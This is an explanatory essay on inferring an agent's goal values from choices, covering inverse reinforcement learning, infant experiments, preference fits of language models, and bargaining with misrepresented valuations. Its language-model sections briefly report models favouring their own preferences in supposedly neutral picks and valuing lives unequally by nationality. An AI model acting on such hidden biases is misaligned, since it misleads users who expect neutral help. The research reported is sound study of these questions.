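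Refusals are also easy to miss. An observer beside a toll road sees the agents that pay but not those that stayed home because of the toll, so most of its evidence gives only lower bounds on how much agents value their goals.

### A strong wish or a careful choice

Real agents do make mistakes, and this softens the bounds. If the agent sometimes sets out when it shouldn't, a single trip doesn't prove that C is worth 12. Treating the trip as one option and staying put as the other, the chance of going is

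P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V − 12))).

Suppose the observer watches for years and finds that the agent goes on 90% of days. Then β(V − 12) must equal ln 9, or about 2.20. A value of 14 fits if β is 1.10, a value of 20 fits if β is 0.27, and a value of 100 fits if β is 0.025. The agent may want C a lot and choose carelessly, or want it a little and choose carefully. Watching for more years would measure the 90% more precisely, but it wouldn't separate these explanations. Observing the agent at a second price would separate them, as the next section explains.

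The agent's route can help because it depends on β, even though V cancels out. If the agent takes a particular 12-step route nine times as often as a particular 14-step one, β is ln 9 / 2, or 1.10, and V must be 14. This works only if the agent chooses its route as carefully as it decides whether to go, and someone may think hard about whether to go but then wander absent-mindedly along the way.

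This inference also works only because the observer knows that a step costs 1. If the costs are unknown too, the observer could double V and the cost of every step, halve β, and predict exactly the same behaviour. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies this problem in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. From behaviour alone, a highly rational player with low stakes looks the same as an erratic player with high stakes.

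Virk and colleagues solve this by assuming the overall size of the rewards. The observer can then recover both the rewards and β, provided the players don't choose all their actions equally often and the game is varied enough to separate the different sources of reward. If the assumed size is wrong, β is wrong by the same factor. In one of their tests, the true size was 5 and the true β was 0.5, so an observer who assumed a size of 1 would estimate β at 2.5. The observer would still get the relative importance of the different rewards right. Virk and colleagues consider this enough for many purposes, but the observer still can't tell how much is at stake.

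The same assumption affects conclusions about real animals. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, sort recorded journeys by what the traveller wants and how steadily it pursues it. Their example is two shoppers heading for the same electronics shop, one directly and the other with detours into side corridors. In 140 autumn migration tracks from 79 white storks, their method found four types of preference and three levels of steadiness. To get a unique answer, they give all the preferences the same overall size. A stork described as less steady could equally be one that cares less about where it goes, because both would leave the same track.

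### Missing alternatives, different means and different scales

The accuracy of a floor or ceiling depends on how well the observer knows the agent's alternatives. Suppose the agent's house is full of smoke, so that staying put would cost it 8. The walk to C then shows only that C is worth at least 4. Or suppose the agent refuses the toll of 20 because it knows another way to get what it wants from C, at a cost of 10. Both ways give it V, so V cancels again and the refusal sets no ceiling. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that if the observer's model omits such circumstances, their effects can be included in the estimated reward. A model that omitted the smoke would then overestimate how much the agent values C.

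Tolls are usually in money, and money is worth more to some agents than to others. Suppose one traveller would walk an extra step to save a coin, while a richer one would do so only to save ten. If both pay a toll of five coins, the poorer traveller's floor rises from 12 to 17 and the richer one's only to 12.5. A traveller with just fifteen coins can't pay a toll of twenty, so we can't infer how much it wants C from the fact that it turns back.

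An agent's choices also leave the zero point and unit of its utilities arbitrary, even if the observer knows all the alternatives and can offer the agent any gamble. Economists describe such choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the gamble with the highest average. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a certain visit to A and an even chance of C or nothing. Utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for A and 2 for C fit this choice, but so do 10, 60 and 110. In both cases, A is halfway between nothing and C.

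The unit of utility is arbitrary, which is harmless when predicting one agent but prevents comparisons between two. The observer could multiply all of one agent's utilities by a hundred without changing any prediction, so the observer can't tell from choices alone which agent wants goal C more. Measuring value by what an agent would give up avoids the arbitrary unit, but the result then depends on what is being given up. If Ann would walk 30 steps or pay 10 coins to reach C, and Ben would walk 15 steps or pay 40 coins, Ann values it more in steps and Ben values it more in coins, perhaps only because Ann is fitter and Ben is richer.

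### Which rewards behaviour can identify

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have reached the same conclusion in a more general form. In their models, every action in every state can have its own reward, so the value of a goal is only one part of what the observer must infer. Rawat and Rust explain that the odds of an agent choosing one action over another reveal only the difference between the two actions' total future values.

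Counting shows how much is missing. The grid has 49 squares and four moves from each, which makes 196 unknown rewards if bumping into the edge counts as a move. The four probabilities on each square must add up to 1, so the agent's complete policy supplies only 147 independent numbers and leaves 49 rewards undetermined, one per square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this freedom is real. The observer can pick any number v(s) for each state s, and exactly one reward function then makes those numbers the true future values and still produces the observed policy π:

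r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks rewards for each step of delay, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that action a may lead to.

All the reward functions that fit are related by a change called potential shaping, which adds a bonus to the agent's reward when it enters a state and subtracts the same bonus when it leaves. Without discounting, the bonuses along the way cancel, so the total reward changes by the same amount for every route from the start to C. Adding 100 to the value of C is a change of this kind if every journey ends there. With discounting, the bonus on entry must be multiplied by γ to have the same effect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data is, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result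 to continuous states and actions.

What an observer can learn depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would remain uncertain about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind from a single environment. The table omits rewards for events that can't happen and differences in reward that average out over an action's random outcomes.

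| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action, with β known | Potential shaping |
| Choices between gambles over whole journeys | The scale and zero point of each journey's total reward |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with β known | Nothing |

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about how much it values a goal than one that doesn't. If a perfect agent always goes to C, the observer learns only that C is worth at least 12 to it. If an agent with a known β of 1.10 goes to C on 90% of days, C must be worth exactly 14 to it, because the rate of mistakes depends on how much is at stake. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference relies heavily on the mistakes following the assumed formula. The last row also requires far more than watching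 the agent walk, because someone must ask it to compare arbitrary pieces of behaviour, including doing nothing.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, such as zero for staying at home. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. In their extreme example, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability, so the agent likes each habitual move for its own sake. If someone builds a wall across its path, the model predicts that the agent will keep making the same moves with the same probabilities and walk into the wall, whereas an agent that wanted to reach C would go round it.

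Seeing how the agent responds to the wall would therefore help. Cao and colleagues prove that if β is known, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines all the rewards up to a constant. Behaviour in the same environment under two different discount rates can also determine them. Some predictions require less information about the rewards, and Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. But all these results assume a formula for how rewards become behaviour, and the previous section showed that almost any reward fits without one.

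### Haste, risk and persistence

The goal's value V cancels out only if every route delivers it in full. When routes differ in how soon they reach the goal or how likely they are to reach it, the agent's choice between them depends on V.

Suppose the flat road to C takes 12 minutes and 12 units of effort, while a steep shortcut takes 8 minutes and 16 units. If the value of C, V, shrinks by 5% for every minute of delay, arriving four minutes earlier preserves about 12% of V that would otherwise be lost. The shortcut requires 4 more units of effort, so it is worth taking only if V is more than about 32.5. An observer who sees the agent take the shortcut can therefore infer that V is at least that high. If the agent took the flat road instead, the lower bound would be only about 22, because that route requires 12 units of effort and about 54% of V is left after 12 minutes.

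The observer has to know how impatient the agent is. If the value shrank by only 1% a minute, the same haste would mean that C was worth at least 110. If the agent instead pays a fixed fine for lateness, such as 2 per minute, that is just another cost and V cancels as before. Under the model from Evans and colleagues, Alice's walk past the donut shop likewise gave a lower and an upper bound on the value of the café, but only for an assumed discount rate and donut value.

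Both taking a risk and avoiding one can be evidence that an agent values a goal highly. An agent that crosses a deep ravine, where a fall would hurt it badly, accepts an extra cost, which raises the minimum value we can infer for the goal, as a toll would. But if the risk is of failing to reach the goal, caution is the sign of high value. Suppose a short route costs 6 and succeeds nine times in ten, while a safe route costs 12 and always succeeds. If the goal is worth V to the agent, the safe route is better when V − 12 is greater than 0.9V − 6, which means that V is more than 60. In both cases the relevant risk is the one the agent believes it is taking, so walking on thin ice isn't evidence of high value if the agent doesn't know the ice is thin.

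Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal's value than it looks. Suppose the agent has taken six of its twelve steps to C when it finds the road blocked, and the detour will take fifteen more. If it carries on, it will walk 21 steps in total, but by then C needs to be worth only 15 steps to it, because it can't get the first six back. An agent that hates to waste the steps it has already taken would carry on even if C were worth less than that.

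### Infants' inferences from effort

People seem to infer value from effort in this way from a very early age. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested 80 infants with cartoons in which a round character jumped a low barrier to reach a square character but turned back from a medium one. To reach a triangle character, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. As with the two tolls, these choices place the square's value between the effort of jumping the low and medium barriers, and the triangle's between the effort of jumping the medium and high ones.

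The infants then saw the round character standing on level ground between the two others, with both equally easy to reach. They looked longer when it chose the square, and psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise. The experimenters repeated the test with ramps and with gaps in the ground, so that no single feature of the movement, such as its height or length, could explain all the results.

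| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when it chose the square | When it chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |
| All three | 80 | 27.0 s | 21.6 s |

The differences are modest compared with the variation between infants (a standard deviation of about 14 seconds), but they are all in the same direction. Liu and colleagues predicted the direction for the ramps and gaps but not for the barriers. The character approached and refused each target equally often, for the same length of time and with the same sounds, so the infants couldn't have used frequency, duration or displays of emotion instead of the effort each action required.

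The infants' task was much easier than measuring a value. They only had to rank two goals of the same agent, so they did not need a common scale between agents, and the paper describes their representations of reward as ordinal. They could have solved the task from the medium obstacle alone, which the character crossed for the triangle but not for the square. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence against that shortcut from later experiments with a similar design.

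Those experiments varied danger instead of effort. The character made physically identical jumps over trenches of different depths and never fell. Thirty-two thirteen-month-olds looked longer when the character chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds versus 21.5). Ten-month-olds did not do this consistently, so the ability to consider possible harm may develop later than the ability to consider effort.

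Infants can also recognise a goal without knowing its value. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when a new option appears, even if the infants have no evidence about which option it prefers. The benchmark *AGENT* (2021) has since adapted the effort experiment for machine observers.

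### When the value is clearer than the goal

Sometimes the value of a goal is easier to infer than the goal itself. Suppose a company quietly buys twenty adjoining farms at three times the market price. Its neighbours can be confident that the company values the project highly, but they may not know whether the project is a factory, an airport or a reservoir.

The same can happen on the grid. Suppose the only road east has a gate with a toll of 50, and the candidate goals are A and C. The agent pays the toll and takes three steps east. If it wants A, A must be worth at least 56, and if it wants C, C must be worth at least 62, so its goal is worth at least 56 either way. But both goals lie beyond the gate, and they are still tied at 0.50 under Masters and Sardina's cost formula.

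Dafoe and colleagues discuss costly signals, which are actions that reveal something because they would be too hard to fake. Their example is a good grade in an arduous course, which shows that a student has certain aptitudes. Paying a toll of 50 similarly shows that the agent has a lot at stake, but not what it is after. Convergent subgoals make this likely, since an agent may give up a lot for them without revealing its final goal.

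An observer can also identify the goal from heavy spending, but only if they already know something about the goals' values. If A is worth at most 20 to anyone, an agent that pays 50 at the gate must be going to C.

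## Estimating value from repeated choices at different prices

An agent that goes to C on 90% of days at a price of 12 steps may value C at 14 steps and choose carefully, or value it at 20 and choose carelessly. The observer can find out which by adding a toll of 8 steps, which raises the price to 20. At that price, the previous section's formula predicts very different behavior in the two cases.

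| Value of C | β | Goes at a price of 12 | Goes at a price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.10 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.27 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 90% | 88% |

Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds of going is β(V − price), which falls in a straight line as the price rises. The steepness of the line is β, and V is the price at which the agent goes half the time. The observer can therefore estimate β and V in four steps.

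1. Offer the goal at several prices, in random order, and record each choice. Changing the alternative also works, since paying the agent 8 to stay put has the same effect as charging it 8 to go.
2. Offer some of the prices many times, to see how consistently the agent chooses.
3. Find the V and β that together make the recorded choices most likely.
4. Use them to predict choices at prices that played no part in the fit.

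The random order matters because an observer who charged the toll only on market days, when the agent has more reason to be at C, would underestimate how sensitive the agent is to price.

Estimates from a few days are rough. Suppose the agent's true value is 20 and the observer watches it for 20 days at the higher price. The agent will make between 6 and 14 trips about 96% of the time. Even if the observer knows the 90% figure exactly, the estimated value would be 17.8 after 6 trips and 25 after 14.

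The fourth step is necessary because a formula with two unknowns can fit almost any pair of percentages. If the agent goes on 90% of days at a price of 12 and 50% at 20, the formula fits perfectly and predicts 75% at 16. If the agent also goes on 90% of days at 16, it is probably not careless in the way the formula assumes. It may choose very carefully on four days out of five and toss a coin on the fifth, which would also produce 90% at 12 and 50% at 20. Both accounts put V at 20, but at a price of 40 the first predicts that the agent would almost never go, while the second predicts one day in ten.

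### What a consistency test can establish

Economists call the preferences inferred from people's choices revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts these with stated preferences, or what people say they want, which often reflect their ideals or what sounds respectable. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether a set of purchases could come from someone with a single, stable set of preferences.

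Suppose a shopper has 10 coins to spend each day. On Monday bread costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and she buys two loaves and four coffees. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and two coffees. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only 8 coins. Monday's purchase implies she prefers Monday's basket, and Tuesday's implies the opposite, so no fixed preferences that favour more over less can explain both. Afriat's test checks for contradictions like this, including ones that run through a chain of purchases. If there are none, some utility function fits every purchase.

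Many utility functions can fit the same purchases. Any function that ranks the baskets in the same order fits equally well, so passing the test doesn't show how much the shopper cares. It doesn't even show that she cares at all, since someone who spends half her money on each item out of habit would also pass. The test is also easy to pass if prices hardly change, because the purchases are then unlikely to be inconsistent.

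Failing the test is also hard to interpret, because a single slip is enough to fail. The agent that values C at 20 with a β of 0.27 stays at home on some days when the price is 12 and goes on some days when it is 20, which contradicts any fixed value. Economists often measure how serious the contradictions are with an index that Afriat also proposed. The shopper's contradiction disappears if we assume she wastes a fifth of her money, so her score is 0.8 out of 1. Fitting V and β together goes further, because it uses the pattern of contradictions to estimate how much an agent values its goal.

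### How people weigh a stranger's payoff

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses a joint fit to estimate how much people care about what a stranger gets. In the game, one player chooses between two allocations of points, such as five for themselves and one for the other player, or three each. The other player can't respond.

In the usual version of this game, the chooser divides a fixed sum. Each point given away both helps the other player and narrows the gap between them, so an observer can't tell kindness from a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues instead drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 combinations. Seventy-three undergraduates played in groups of four to eight, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting another player's choice, and gave about 120 responses each.

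The Utility Bayesian Model assumes each chooser has a utility function and a temperature, which is 1/β. A predictor starts with a probability distribution over the chooser's weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice. Stanley and colleagues chose the utility function by comparing 526 candidates, with a penalty for complexity. The best had four weights, for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that control how quickly these effects grow with the number of points.

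An earlier experiment tested the updating rule with 83 other people, who watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The characters had fixed motives, such as helping everyone or beating the other player. The model's error score on people's predictions was 5,811, compared with about 8,470 for the best of more than 15,000 rival models that sorted the characters into a few types. People seem to place others on a scale of selfishness, at least when they see many choices.

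The table gives the average weights from the game between people. A positive weight in the last two rows means the chooser dislikes the inequality.

| Weight on | Choosers | What predictors expected at first |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other player's payoff | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Predictors correctly expected choosers to care mostly about themselves. But they also expected choosers to mind being behind, and choosers were more averse to being ahead.

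Stanley and colleagues also report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as much as the other player's. This figure is less reliable than the averages in the table because it comes from only 30 of the 73 participants. The calculation excludes anyone with a negative weight on either payoff, and about a third had a negative weight on the other player's. Among those 30, the weight on the chooser's own payoff averaged 75.5% of the two weights combined, or a ratio of about three to one. A few people who gave the other player almost no weight pull the average ratio up to nine.

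The ratio also depends on how many points are at stake. With the average weights and exponents, a chooser values one extra point for themselves about 14 times as much as one extra point for the other player. For four extra points, the ratio is about 7. Neither figure includes the dislike of being ahead, which makes a chooser with the larger payoff more generous.

The estimates for individuals are less reliable than the group averages. When the method was tested on 60 simulated choices per person with known weights, the true and estimated values correlated at 0.83 for a chooser's own payoff and 0.86 for the other player's, but at 0.60 for being ahead and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. The choice of formula also matters, since a different one, which counts gains and losses from a midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 people better. The game may also overstate generosity, because players knew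 they might meet again.

### Language models playing games

In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, reported a similar study of three open models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, each with about 30 billion parameters. The models played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round:

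- In the public goods game, a contribution costs the player something and benefits the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose tokens unless their contributions together reach a threshold.
- In the common-pool game, both draw on a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

Choices also raised or lowered an environmental score that paid neither player. Apart from a constant factor, the utility function is

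U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + hE,

where X is the model's own total, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weight m is for money, and a is the share of it that goes to the partner's money. The weights q and h are for inequality and the environment. Abels and colleagues require m + |q| + h to equal 1, so the fit gives only relative priorities, as in Virk and colleagues' games.

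Five more parameters describe how the model decides: β, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last move, and how often it moves at random. A low contribution could mean either that the model gives little weight to its partner's interests or that it doesn't plan ahead. The program allows for both explanations by estimating these parameters together with the preferences.

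For each game, the models faced 500 scenarios with different payoffs, lengths and partners. They played 400 of these once and the other 100 ten times each, which shows how consistent their choices are. In some versions of the public goods game, contributing harmed the environment, so a model that cared about its partner and one that cared about the environment would choose differently. The models played both without instructions about what to value and under 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own money.

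The personas provide a rough check on the method. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. Extreme weights were easy to distinguish, but finer differences were not. Intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A persona meant to care only about the environment had a fitted environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. These gaps could come from the models' behaviour or from the method, since nobody knows what a model following a persona values.

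Predictions on new scenarios are a better test. Fitting preferences and decision parameters together predicted choices better than either fitting only the decision parameters with the intended preferences held fixed or fitting preferences while assuming nearly perfect choices. A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in another, usually at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended preferences.

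### What the model expects of its partner

The prompt told the language model what rule its partner would follow, such as copying the model's last move. All these estimates assume that the model took this rule as true and planned accordingly.

The estimate of a can depend heavily on what the observer assumes the player expects from its partner. Suppose each token contributed to the public good costs the contributor 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8, which is within the range the study used. A selfish player who expects a fixed contribution from the partner should give nothing. One who expects the partner to copy its move should give in every round but the last, since it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 in the next round. If the observer wrongly assumes that this second player expects a fixed contribution, its giving seems to make sense only if (1 − a) × 0.4 is less than a × 0.8. The observer would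 then mistake the player for an altruist with a of at least 1/3, when a is really zero.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that wrong expectations could distort the estimated preferences, and they did not test partners whose rules the models had to work out. But this problem largely doesn't affect one of their main findings, which compares the games with 15 separate tests of preferences, ten established and five of their own design. In some of these tests, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. Without a persona, all three models valued the recipient's tokens about as much as their own in these tests, but gave the partner's tokens almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the last round, when no later response is possible. In the last round of the public goods game, a wrong guess about the partner can't explain a selfish choice, because the partner's current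 move doesn't change how many tokens a contribution takes from the model or gives the partner. Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 still kept much more for themselves in that round than the tests predicted. The evidence from the other two games is weaker because the partner's move affects the best choice even in the last round.

### Asking instead of watching

Asking agents about their preferences is much easier than arranging hundreds of games. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first option, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

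They then gave every outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The variances do the job of β, so a model that often changes its answer has close averages or large variances.

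Larger models' answers fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about different quantities of the same thing and used the answers to calculate exchange rates. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Some researchers skip the repeated questions and read the probabilities of the answers directly from the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions these probabilities must meet to count as stable preferences. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options should give each label a probability of one half, wherever the label appears in the question. The way models work doesn't guarantee this, so researchers have to check.

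### Whether stated choices predict behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. The researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about preferences, and naming a painting takes no effort.

A stricter test is whether a model works harder for something it claims to want. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. For each task, they were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking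 in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other.

Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the better outcome in 51.2% of the pairs that they did not call a tie, with a margin of error that includes 50%. Other changes to the prompt had clear effects:

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Higher-ranked outcome instead of lower-ranked | 51.2% |
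| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it. The results for harmful causes also show that the models didn't simply ignore what the prize would fund. Zhou and Ackerman found that a prize for either of the two outcomes being compared produced no better work than no prize. Most of the outcomes involved saving lives, so a model might care a great deal about both and rank one only slightly higher, but then either prize should have improved its work. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

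In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences influenced their behaviour where they should have had no effect. The researchers asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to pick at random between two activities for an undecided user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked their own favourites more often. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

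The two sets of results are compatible if preferences mainly affect choices that don't require a model to give anything up, such as which of two activities to name. The money transfer result doesn't fit this explanation, but it was only exploratory. For now, a fitted utility is good evidence of what a model will choose when asked a similar question, but poor evidence of how hard it will work to get the outcome.

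### Signs that an estimate is wrong

Even an agent with no wish to mislead can produce choices that fit the formula well and still give a wrong value.

The clearest reason to doubt an estimated value is that it changes with the wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the typical exchange rate between two outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47, so a trade of ten lives for one in one setting could easily become four for one in another. Asking with no task doesn't give a neutral average of the other settings either. In a related test that ranked countries, it moved all five models towards richer countries.

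The options on offer can matter as much as the wording. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared stated values with choices in 24 models. The two correlated much more strongly when models could answer "neutral" or abstain while stating their values. But when models could also abstain from the choices, so many did that the correlation fell to zero or became negative. Forcing a model to choose can therefore make it appear to have a preference when it has none.

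Too little variation in price is harder to notice, because the fit can look excellent. If the observer of the grid tries only prices of 12 and 13, an agent that values C at 14 should go to C on 75% of days at the higher price, one that values it at 20 on 87%, and one that values it at 100 on 90%. Telling the last two apart would take hundreds of days. An observer should also test the fit with a very different value. If it is hardly any worse, the prices were too close together.

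The agent's goal can also change during the trial. Suppose an agent with a β of 1.10 values C at 26 for the first half of the trial and at 14 for the second. Over the whole trial, it goes on 95% of days when the price is 12 and 50% of days when the price is 20. The best fit is a careless agent with a β of 0.37 that values C at 20, though the real agent never valued C at 20. Collecting more days in the same way would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Fitting the two halves separately reveals the change, because at a price of 20 the agent goes almost every day in the first half and almost never in the second.

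## Value as private information in bargaining

An agent's choices indicate how much it wants a goal most reliably when it gains nothing by misleading the observer. In bargaining, an agent usually can gain by misleading the other side, because the deal it gets depends on how much the other side thinks it wants the goal. Two agents can therefore each know exactly what the other wants and still miss a deal that would benefit both, because one misjudges how much the other wants it.

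### What a mistake costs

Suppose two agents want the same prize. The proposer offers the responder a share, and the responder either accepts or fights for the whole prize. Each has a 50% chance of winning a fight. Each agent's payoff is measured as a percentage of the prize's value to that agent, so fighting is worth 50 minus the harm from fighting.

The proposer's cost is 20. A fight would take the responder 20 steps of effort, and the more the responder values the prize, the smaller that effort is as a share of the prize's value.

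| | Keen responder | Less keen responder |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 200 steps | 50 steps |
| Cost of a fight, as a share of the prize | 10 | 40 |
| Payoff from fighting | 40 | 10 |
| Shares for the responder that suit both sides | 40 to 70 | 10 to 70 |

The upper limit is 70 because the proposer can get 30 by fighting. A proposer that knew the responder's type would offer exactly 40 or 10, and the two would not fight.

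A proposer that doesn't know how keen the responder is can make a safe offer of 40 or a risky offer of 10. Both types accept 40, which leaves the proposer with 60. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when the responder is less keen, but when the responder is keen it has to fight and its payoff is 30. If q is the probability that the responder is less keen, the average payoff from offering 10 is 90q + 30(1 − q), which is more than the 60 from offering 40 when q is above 50%.

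When q is 60%, the low offer earns the proposer 66 on average but leads to a fight 40% of the time. Each fight wastes 30, the sum of the two sides' costs. The proposer has reasoned correctly from what it knows, yet when a fight occurs, both sides would have preferred any split that gave the keen responder between 40 and 70.

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a model of this kind to ask why states fight when fighting is wasteful. He proved that both sides always prefer some peaceful split to fighting if they can divide the prize finely, neither likes gambling, and each has a true probability of winning a fight. He also showed that when the responder's cost could lie anywhere in a range, a proposer whose own cost is low enough will always risk a fight. For example, if the responder's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, the proposer's best offer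 is 35, and 30% of responders will fight. The proposer would make an offer that everyone accepts only if its own cost were at least 50.

### Why asking doesn't help

The proposer would learn nothing by asking how keen the responder is. If it believed the answer, a less keen responder could claim to be keen and be offered 40 instead of 10. Both types would therefore claim to be keen, and the proposer would still offer 10. Fearon proves that if the responder's words don't themselves affect either side's payoff, the proposer makes the same offer whatever the responder says, and the risk of a fight doesn't change. His proof doesn't cover proposers that choose their offers at random, though he suspects the result holds for them too. Talk can help if the agents will meet again often enough for a reputation to matter.

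Whether agents overstate or understate how much they want something depends on what happens if there is no deal. If the alternative is a fight over a prize, fighting is worth more to an agent that wants the prize more, so agents exaggerate how much they want it. A buyer in a shop gets nothing without a deal, and a keen buyer would pay more, so buyers pretend to care less than they do. But states sometimes hide their willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

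Fearon finds both kinds of misrepresentation in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia had reason to give it whether or not it would fight. Germany's secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, for his part, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria. Fearon suggests that Britain may therefore have seen the need for a stronger warning too late.

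Such cases show the mechanism is plausible, but they can't show why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't, since states nearly always have secrets and reasons to mislead. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, the proposer makes the same offer with the same information every time, and whether a fight follows depends only on which responder it faces.

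### Costly signals

A signal is informative if a keen agent would send it and a less keen one would not. Suppose the proposer is now fairer and offers the midpoint of the acceptable range once it thinks it knows the responder's type. It offers 55 to a keen responder and 40 to a less keen one, so either type gains 15 from being taken for keen. Suppose also that the responder can walk ten pointless steps in public. The keen responder loses 5% of the prize's value by walking and the less keen one loses 20%, so only the keen one gains by it.

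This signal works because the same effort is a smaller sacrifice for an agent with more at stake. The keen agent must also gain something from being believed, and in the original example it would not. There the proposer offers only 40 to a responder it believes is keen, and the responder can get that by fighting, so it has no reason to take even one step.

Walking pointless steps is an example of what Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls sinking costs. The alternative is tying hands, in which an agent arranges to suffer later if it backs down. Suppose the responder makes a public pledge and will lose 30 if it accepts a share below 40. Even a responder that wants the prize less will now fight if offered less than 40, so the pledge is believable without revealing how much the responder wants the prize.

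In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. War can result, for example, when the responder is also unsure about the proposer. A keen responder that thinks the proposer's fighting cost is 20 might bind itself to refuse anything below 60. If the cost is actually 5, the proposer will give up no more than 55, and they will fight even though any share from 40 to 55 would have suited both.

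*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of cost and tests how credible people find signals of each kind. In an online experiment, 1,707 American adults read that country X had threatened war unless country Z left a disputed territory. The signal's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

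| Kind of cost | When X pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it fights | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

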